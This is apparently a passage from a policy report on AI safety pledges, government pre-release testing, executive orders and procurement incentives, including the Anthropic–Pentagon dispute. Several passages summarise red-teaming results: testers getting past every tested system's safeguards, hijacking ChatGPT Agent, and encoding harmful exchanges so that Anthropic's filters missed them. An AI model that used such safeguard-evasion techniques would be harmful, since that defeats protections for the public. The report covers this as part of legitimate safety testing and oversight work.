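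Meta could have accepted the EU's safety chapter and rejected its copyright chapter, but it turned down both. It had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and did so in February 2025. The EU's safety chapter is more detailed than the Seoul text, and a regulator checks whether signatories follow it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Week in AI Governance*, thought this added enforcement would make even Anthropic do more than before. Meta probably objected to the safety chapter's detail, the supervision or both.

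Some companies that signed had similar complaints. Google said the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, and it worried about rules that might expose trade secrets, but it signed anyway, evidently because it decided that staying out would be worse.

### The White House accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains four commitments, which Mascellino describes in detail:

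1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

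The six companies that signed had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Many signatures may therefore change little, as with the climate pledges in Unger's review. The external auditor and the board committee could still matter at a company that had neither.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports by Semafor and Politico that trace the idea to a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then helped gather support. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", a goal that almost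 guarantees modest terms.

Four months earlier, he had played a key role in persuading President Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Both actions fit a preference for letting companies write their own rules.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, which could include breaking a public promise.

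In return for signing, the companies got regular meetings at which they will set safety standards. These meetings could become valuable because the text leaves open the possibility that its four steps will become law, and companies that helped write the standards would have a head start.

The larger benefit may be continued freedom from regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But if the accord helped to delay regulation, companies that did not sign gain just as much.

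Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. The reason is unknown. A general objection to voluntary pledges seems unlikely, because both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the EU code. The accord also doesn't seem to have been limited to companies focused on building frontier models, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed it.

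The original accord had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, the six signatories met the government's AI task force and agreed on some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, give the details:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls.
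- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can find out whether a company has announced a plan, and probably whether it has hired an auditor. It is much harder to tell from the outside whether the controls work, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their assessments.

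Even if an auditor found a serious breach, there would be no membership benefit to withdraw, so better inspection alone cannot satisfy the compliance condition. Companies may still keep their promises because doing so takes little effort, or because they fear bad publicity or a new law.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call six weeks after the White House accord. Sources differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. The table at the start of this section follows the Dutch government's list.

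Developers committed to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This could be a serious duty, because much of the danger from a new model may arise before its release. The promise on outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to decline.

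The text also accommodates companies that let anyone download their model weights. It mentions the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, but calls for preserving the benefits of open models. The shutdown promise covers only what a developer can control, so it does not require developers to recall a model that people have already downloaded. Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which release or distribute open models, were able to sign on these terms.

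The declaration's signatories agreed that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety, but did not name any. CeSIA, a French safety organisation, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement.

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google's and Meta's reasons for staying out are unknown. Meta had proposed its own voluntary accord six weeks earlier, so it was evidently willing to make some public promises about safety.

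### What makes companies sign?

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
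| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If benefits mattered most, the EU code should have attracted more developers than the other pledges, because it was the only one that offered a legal advantage. Most leading developers signed it, but nearly all of them had already signed pledges that offered no material benefit, so they might have signed this one anyway. Meta had signed both earlier pledges but refused to sign the code.

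Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code is weak evidence against the theory of clubs, because the benefit of signing is small for a company of Meta's size. Nordhaus found that a small tariff fails to hold a club together when the target is demanding. Refusing would be harder if signing were a condition of selling in Europe, although the code would then no longer be voluntary.

Light obligations explain Meta's choices better. Meta signed the two White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, which let companies judge their own compliance, but refused to sign the code that a regulator would supervise. Light obligations do not explain why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the 2026 accord, which would have required little of them, or why Google stayed out of the Paris Call. When neither joining nor refusing has much effect on a company, it can decide for minor reasons, such as disliking particular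 wording or not wanting to give a rival credit.

A public request from a government also seems to help, but it matters which government is asking. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in Washington in September 2026 but not in Paris in November. They may have cared more about pleasing their own government, or they may not have wanted to join an agreement that it had declined to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris even though the US government did not.

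The pledges with the lightest terms also tended to be announced with a president and heavy press coverage. With only nine companies and five pledges, it is impossible to tell whether companies signed because of the light terms or the publicity. More importantly, no government has yet offered a large benefit in return for a heavy obligation. Companies' willingness to sign the existing pledges is therefore a poor guide to whether they would accept outside inspectors or a limit on the speed of development, even for a generous reward.

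## What does a developer gain from government testing before release?

None of the five pledges requires a developer to give a government an unreleased model, but most leading American developers have separately agreed to do so. In this pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. Developers take on more with such testing than with most public promises, but they also benefit, because government testers know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's own staff may not be allowed to know.

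The main American tester is a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

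OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

### How a testing agreement works

The full agreements are not public, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main steps. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

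1. The developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, and frequently to a version with its safeguards weakened or removed.
2. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities. Experts from other agencies can join them, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.
3. The developer hears what the evaluators found. Specialists from across government also give feedback through TRAINS, a task force on AI and national security.
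4. The developer decides what to fix. Testers may then try to break the new version.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and CAISI can continue testing it afterwards.

The tests cover risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to Desmarais (2026). Testers want a version without safeguards because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to produce the instructions. They also test the ordinary version to see how hard it is to get that information out.

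By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Nothing it has announced gives it the power to stop a release.

The UK AI Security Institute works in much the same way. It has no legal power to demand a model, and it does not certify models as safe. Much of its work is attacking safeguards, often over several rounds as the developer repairs them. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

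The two institutes also work together. When the American institute signed its 2024 agreements, it planned to work with its British partner to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements, according to an article reposted by longform.social.

### What the testers have found

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in it. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on any website they were logged in to. CAISI's testers had to combine ordinary software flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

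That was a useful service, although CAISI did much of this testing after the product's release. Early access to the system helped it understand how the parts fitted together, but a skilled outsider could in principle have found the same flaws.

Earlier in the process, according to Anthropic, American and British testers found a way to encode harmful exchanges so that its filters for dangerous questions and answers missed them. The testers had access to several versions of those filters. Anthropic then redesigned its safeguards, because a patch for that one code would not have stopped others.

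Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to publicise the findings once they had fixed the flaws. The accounts show that government testers can find serious flaws, but not how often they do or how many findings developers ignored.

Private firms can do some of this testing, but they usually cannot match a government's classified knowledge. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and the filter sorted test conversations with 96% accuracy. A company without access to nuclear secrets would have trouble writing such a list, or even knowing whether a model's answer was right.

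How much a developer values advice from government testers depends on what it would lose if its model were misused. Other people would bear much of the harm, so the developer may place little value on advice that prevents misuse.

### A contact, a reputation and a say in the rules

Developers can also gain from a working relationship with CAISI, which the Commerce Department designated as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and developing good practice. This could save a good deal of time for a company that might otherwise deal with half a dozen agencies.

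Testing may improve a company's reputation too. Microsoft wrote that agreements like its own are essential to building trust in advanced AI. However, a company can truthfully tell customers that the government tested its model even if the results were poor, because it does not have to publish them. Customers who understand this will not pay much extra for a tested model.

Influence over future standards may be worth more. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating release standards with developers. A company that has spent two years working with the testers probably knows better which rules are practical, and officials may trust its advice more. But developers can also have influence without a known testing agreement. Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, which could become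 the basis of a law, when Meta had no publicly announced testing agreement.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a second route to government testing. The order gave officials 60 days to prepare two things.

One was a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials but makes the final decision.

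The order set up a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", a group of early users that the developer and the government select together. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

This route is narrower than CAISI's agreements because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design of the process, while the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. So developers had a second set of officials to deal with, even though CAISI was supposed to be the industry's main contact.

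The order's pre-release section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This reassured companies that feared a licensing system, but the section does not ban licensing and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that cooperates for a month and gets nothing useful back cannot sue for the help it expected.

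The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). An official said that talks on the next steps had begun. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that companies could see the framework, but on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not published it.

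Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules on confidentiality or review length secret. A smaller company that was not invited to read those rules cannot judge whether joining is worthwhile, and outsiders cannot tell whether participants get anything that other companies do not.

### Why did Meta hold out?

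By June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer without a testing agreement. On 23 June, the New York Times reported that officials were pressing it by email to sign one. According to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), Meta said it shared the administration's goals and that "we hope to sign the agreement soon". Quartz reported that a Commerce Department spokesman confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

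Neither side appears to have announced a signed testing agreement by early December, though Meta may have signed one without publicity. Meta did sign the White House accord on 29 September, but that accord requires an external auditor, which Meta can choose, and does not promise the government access to unreleased models.

Pressure explains Meta's change of tone better than the benefits do. OpenAI and Anthropic had been getting expert feedback since 2024, but Meta apparently did not think this feedback was worth signing an agreement for. By late June 2026, its main American rivals had signed, officials were sending emails, and the government's treatment of Anthropic had just shown how badly it could damage a developer's business. If Meta never signed, even this pressure was insufficient.

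A change in how Meta releases its models may also have mattered. Meta had long let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, private. A company that controls access to its model can fix a flaw for every user at once, so it benefits more from feedback that arrives late or continues after release.

Meta also did not need a testing agreement to work with the government, so access to federal users was not one of the agreement's benefits. In September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, had already arranged for agencies to use Llama. GSA (2025) announced that its staff had verified the model's compliance with federal requirements.

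### Delay, secrets and politics

Delay is likely to be the largest cost. Suppose that a month's delay costs a developer $100 million. If the model was ready for release, a 30-day review costs $100 million. If the developer needed 21 of those days for its own final checks, the review adds nine days and costs $30 million. A developer can reduce the cost by starting the tests earlier, but the testers may then examine a version that differs from the one it releases.

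In addition, only trusted partners get access at the end of the 30 days, so a company that wants to sell to everyone at once may wait longer. A holdout does not have to wait at all.

Testing also gives officials information that would be valuable to a developer's rivals, such as how capable its next model is and when it will be released. A version without safeguards would be especially dangerous if stolen. EO 14409 calls for protection against leaks, insider threats and misuse of intellectual property, but the law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the details were still open to negotiation and advised developers to study them before joining.

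The firm also noted that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is classified. It added that voluntary schemes tend to become the standard expected of everybody once most of an industry joins, so companies that stay out may face informal pressure. That could be an advantage for a developer that already tests thoroughly, but it gives a developer that doubts the scheme a reason not to help it get started. Foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

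A developer also has to trust the testers, who have had an unsettled year. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent.

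The arrangement could make testing less valuable to developers, even though there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons. Customers, especially abroad, may trust a favourable result less if they think the White House influenced it. A company on bad terms with the administration may fear that officials will use its results against it.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

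Anthropic had one of the two oldest testing agreements, but the Commerce Department cut off much of the market for its best models anyway. On 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. Mythos 5, a more powerful version, was available to only a small number of customers.

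CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models completely. It applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic shut off the models for everyone to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

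Anthropic said the government gave no details of its security concern. According to Dey, Dastin and Thomas at Reuters, the company understood that officials knew of a way around a safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, which Anthropic called disproportionate.

The department dropped the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to measures against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

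The order came ten days after Trump signed EO 14409, which included an assurance about licensing. The department used a separate power, export controls, to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its models. CAISI, which does the testing, is part of the same department, so a testing agreement evidently does not bind even the rest of that department.

Anthropic may be a special case. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". A company on better terms with the administration might have received a phone call instead of an order. But then its political relations would have protected it, not its willingness to submit models for testing.

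It is also possible that Anthropic's cooperation helped to end the dispute quickly, since officials already knew its staff and its models. One case cannot settle this. For a developer deciding whether to join, what matters is how much an agreement changes the odds. Let *L* be the loss from such an order, *q*ₒ the yearly chance of one for a company outside the testing programme, and *q*ₘ the chance for a member. The protection is worth

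(*q*ₒ − *q*ₘ) × *L*

If a shutdown costs a developer $100 million a month, an 18-day shutdown costs $60 million. If coalition membership cut the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 10% to 5%, that protection would be worth $3 million a year. It would be worth nothing if members were just as likely as non-members to receive a shutdown order, and its value would be negative if officials used what they learned in testing to justify restrictions.

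The episode does show that a government can obtain safety measures by blocking sales. Anthropic accepted new security commitments within three weeks, while Meta had answered polite requests with only a statement of intent. But the threat of blocked sales gives developers no reason to join a coalition if members are as likely to face it as holdouts.

### Can a government refuse to test a holdout?

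Testing is hard to reserve for coalition members. A government most wants to examine the models of careless or secretive companies, and it would miss those if it refused to test outsiders' models.

A government can also test many models without the developer's permission. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with it. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the testers could run the models on their own computers. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, testers can at least open an account and try to get around the safeguards.

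The developer's permission still matters for testing before release, and testers usually need it to test a version of a closed model without safeguards. Permission matters most for safety when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot recall them later.

| What testing offers | Can a holdout get it another way? | What would the government lose by withholding it? |
|---|---|---|
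| Expertise based on classified knowledge | Rarely | A chance to stop a dangerous release |
| A search for ordinary flaws | Yes, from private testers | Early knowledge of flaws that could harm the public |
| A main contact in government | Partly, through lawyers and lobbyists | Very little |
| Public credibility | Partly, from a private auditor | Very little |
| Influence over standards | Yes, if it is important enough to be consulted | Some useful technical advice |

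The benefits that a government can most easily withhold are worth the least to a large company. Classified expertise is the exception, but a threat to withhold it is hard to believe, because officials would surely warn an expelled developer if they learned that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Confidentiality is a more promising reward. CAISI could give members a fixed period to fix a flaw before publishing it, and give holdouts less time. The difference could not be very large, because publishing a serious flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers.

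CAISI could also give members faster reviews. Cutting a review from 30 days to ten would save a developer up to 20 days, or about $67 million at the same cost of delay. That would be a substantial benefit for a company that already submits its models, and CAISI could ask for better documentation or access for more testers in return. Faster reviews would not attract Meta or other holdouts, which can avoid the delay altogether by not taking part. For them, testing is mainly an obligation, and the government would have to offer something else in exchange.

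## Are government contracts valuable enough to buy safety commitments?

Governments buy AI as well as test it, so they could reserve some of their spending for developers that accept safety obligations. In California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom called public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping a market. Governments can also withhold a contract more easily than a warning about a dangerous model, because refusing to buy from a holdout rarely puts anyone at risk. The pressure this creates depends on how much the developer wants government business.

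### Three ways to favour a supplier

An agency can refuse bids from developers that have not passed a safety audit, accept all bids but give audited developers extra points, or approve audited products faster.

Suppose an agency plans to spend $100 million over four years, and the winning developer will keep $20 million as profit, or $5 million a year. For a developer deciding whether to get an audit, the three approaches might compare like this:

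| What the agency does | What the audit changes | Expected value of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts bids only from audited developers | The chance of winning goes from zero to 30% | $6 million |
| Gives audited developers extra points | The chance of winning goes from 30% to 45% | $3 million |
| Approves audited products six months sooner | A developer with a 30% chance of winning would earn six more months of profit | $0.75 million |

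Refusing bids from unaudited developers gives the strongest incentive, but officials may waive the condition if a holdout makes the best product. Giving audited developers extra points when bids are scored is easier to sustain, because an outstanding product can still win without them.

Federal agencies can generally use a cloud product only after it passes a security review called FedRAMP, which is run by GSA, the government's purchasing agency. In August 2025, GSA began prioritizing reviews of widely used AI assistants. It could also reward developers that accept safety audits with faster reviews.

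Federal law generally requires open competition, and agencies have to justify conditions that shut out bidders. An agency could therefore more easily defend requiring suppliers to pass an audit than requiring them to belong to a particular coalition. But a developer could then pass the audit and win the contract while ignoring the coalition's other obligations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. The paper describes four levels of audit and proposes the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. The two highest are not yet feasible. An agency could make the lowest level a minimum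 condition today, since auditors can already carry it out.

### What federal buyers ask for

The White House budget office issued the main federal guidance on buying AI in April 2025, in two memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22. M-25-21 sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, which agencies must test in advance and monitor afterwards. Under M-25-22, agencies are to encourage competition, avoid depending on one supplier, protect government data and favour American products. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* describes how that agency is responding to both memoranda. A third memorandum, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality.

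The government attaches conditions to its purchases, but they mostly concern how an agency will use a product and what kind of answers the product gives. None of the three memoranda rewards a developer for signing a safety pledge or letting CAISI test a model before release.

In March 2026, CAISI and GSA signed an agreement that could eventually connect testing with purchasing. It supports USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help agencies measure the performance, security and functionality of models in everyday government work. CAISI and GSA will also write guidelines for testing models before adoption and develop tools for checking them afterwards.

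GSA said the purpose was to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Neither agency's announcement mentions conditions for developers or a preference for those with testing agreements. The tests have a different purpose from the ones CAISI runs before release. A model that summarises documents accurately and protects government data could do well on USAi even if it would also help someone make a biological weapon.

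The platform could still become a useful source of pressure. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. If employees get used to the models on USAi, a developer missing from it will find it harder to sell to their agencies. GSA could require a CAISI safety evaluation for a place on the platform, which would be simpler than rewriting the rules for every contract.

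### California's certification order

Newsom's March 2026 order gave two state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell to the state. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies for preventing harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system.

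The order says only that the state "may" include the certifications in its contracting process. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* made it sound tougher, arguing that AI vendors must meet the standard or lose a market they can't afford to give up. The recommendations were due on 28 July 2026, as Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* noted, and the state does not appear to have published a final certification since.

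California has since focused more on legal requirements. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked officials to study whether the state should require independent inspectors inside large developers' laboratories and a verified way to shut down frontier models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations in November. They include mandatory safety standards, outside testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

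If these recommendations become law, developers will have to follow them whether or not they sell to the state. California would then have no reason to reward the same measures with contracts, although it could still offer contracts to developers that do more than the law requires. Its turn towards mandates suggests that officials doubt purchasing alone will be enough.

### What happens when buyers ask for disclosure

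Local governments have tried a light minimum condition. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about how their product works. Vendors generally have to submit one before joining the coalition or selling to its members. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

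They scored the FactSheets from one to three on how much useful information each contained. Of the 39 FactSheets, 22 received the lowest score for training data. For performance, 21 reported no results and none received the top score. Vendors did much better at explaining what their products were for, information that also helps sell them.

The interviews suggest why. Several vendors treated the FactSheet as a chance to advertise. Others worried that rivals could get their answers through public records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

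A vendor could meet the FactSheet requirement without telling buyers much, because the coalition mainly checked that the form was complete and many local agencies lack the staff to judge a technical answer. According to the Federation of American Scientists, normal purchasing checks cover cost, qualifications and compliance with existing rules, but governments typically lack the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks. The FactSheets meet the participation condition but fail the compliance condition, because vendors would rarely lose a sale over a vague answer.

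The researchers also planned to ask vendors whether badges, better placement in the coalition's marketplace or faster contracts would make disclosure more worthwhile. Higher badge levels would have brought better rewards. The published paper does not report the vendors' answers, so a government cannot learn from it how much safety these rewards would buy. One vendor did say that sharing more with state and local governments had led to better opportunities, but that is far from agreeing to an audit in return for a badge.

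The study has other limits. Its participants had already chosen to work with the coalition, so they were probably more open to disclosure than most. All of the vendors had 200 employees or fewer, and none was a frontier developer. A badge that brings in three new city contracts could transform a ten-person company but make no noticeable difference to Google.

### How much is the business worth?

In mid-2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These are small amounts for most of the companies involved:

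| Developer | Contract ceiling | Approximate annual revenue | Ceiling as a share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $13 billion (2025) | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $14 billion (annual rate in February 2026) | 1.4% |
| Google | $200 million | $400 billion (parent company Alphabet, 2025) | 0.05% |

Even these shares are too high. A ceiling is the most the government can spend under a contract, and it may spend far less. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract, it committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling. AI companies' revenue has also been growing quickly, so the same contract becomes less important each year.

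Suppose the government spends the full $200 million evenly over two years, and the developer keeps half of it after paying for computing and staff. The contract is then worth $50 million a year. If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, the contract would offset about 15 days of delay a year. If the government spends only a tenth of the ceiling, the contract would offset a day and a half.

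Contracts for other products can be much larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud computing contract with a ceiling of $9 billion, 45 times as large as one of the AI contracts. A government that made safety obligations a condition of its cloud contracts would have far more influence over these companies, but it would also be threatening to disrupt services it depends on every day.

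The prices developers have accepted suggest they want something besides money. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to charge federal agencies $1 for the first year of access to their AI assistants, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The companies probably expected agencies to become paying customers later. They also gained a well-known customer, which can reassure a bank or hospital that a product is secure.

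Nobody seems to have measured what this reputation is worth, but even a small effect would matter. If being a federal supplier raised Anthropic's other sales by 1%, that would add $140 million a year at the company's February 2026 sales rate. That is more than the $100 million a year Anthropic would receive if the Pentagon spent the contract's full value over two years. Google probably gains less, because its customers already know it well.

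Being able to cite the government as a customer is a stronger incentive to join a coalition than to stay in one, because a developer that has supplied the government for three years can still mention that work to other buyers after the contract ends. But being publicly expelled from the coalition may frighten those buyers more than the contract reassured them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a developer will give up government business to keep a safety constraint. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

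Neither side gave way, and at the end of February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA removed the company from USAi, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had never done this to an American company before. The label restricts defence contractors as well as the military.

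Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to its appeal brief, the Pentagon had used two different laws, and each needed a separate challenge.

| Law the Pentagon used | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | The judge blocked the label in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The court refused to suspend the label in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

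Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. One of her main reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after applying the label, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

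*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington found "ample support" for the other label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge. One of the two labels survived, which is enough to keep Anthropic out of much of the Pentagon's work.

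The full cost to Anthropic is disputed. In March, its executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, mostly because other customers might leave. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate because it was asking the court for urgent help. MeriTalk reported that the appeals court saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" when it refused to suspend the label.

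The government also described its restrictions narrowly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that its lawyers in the San Francisco case said defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Under that designation, contractors could also use it as a general tool for writing military software. Anthropic also gained some goodwill, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days of the breakdown.

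Even with these qualifications, Anthropic risked much more than one $200 million contract to keep two limits on how the military could use its models. A developer that cares this much about a constraint will not drop it for an ordinary government contract. A holdout might still add a constraint for the same money, since it may lack Anthropic's unusually strong views and fast-growing commercial business.

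The dispute also shows that government purchasing can work against safety commitments. Hours after Trump's order in February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. It said its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. According to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, the Pentagon later made an agreement with eight AI vendors for classified work. In March, GSA proposed a contract clause that would have let civilian agencies use AI products for any lawful government purpose.

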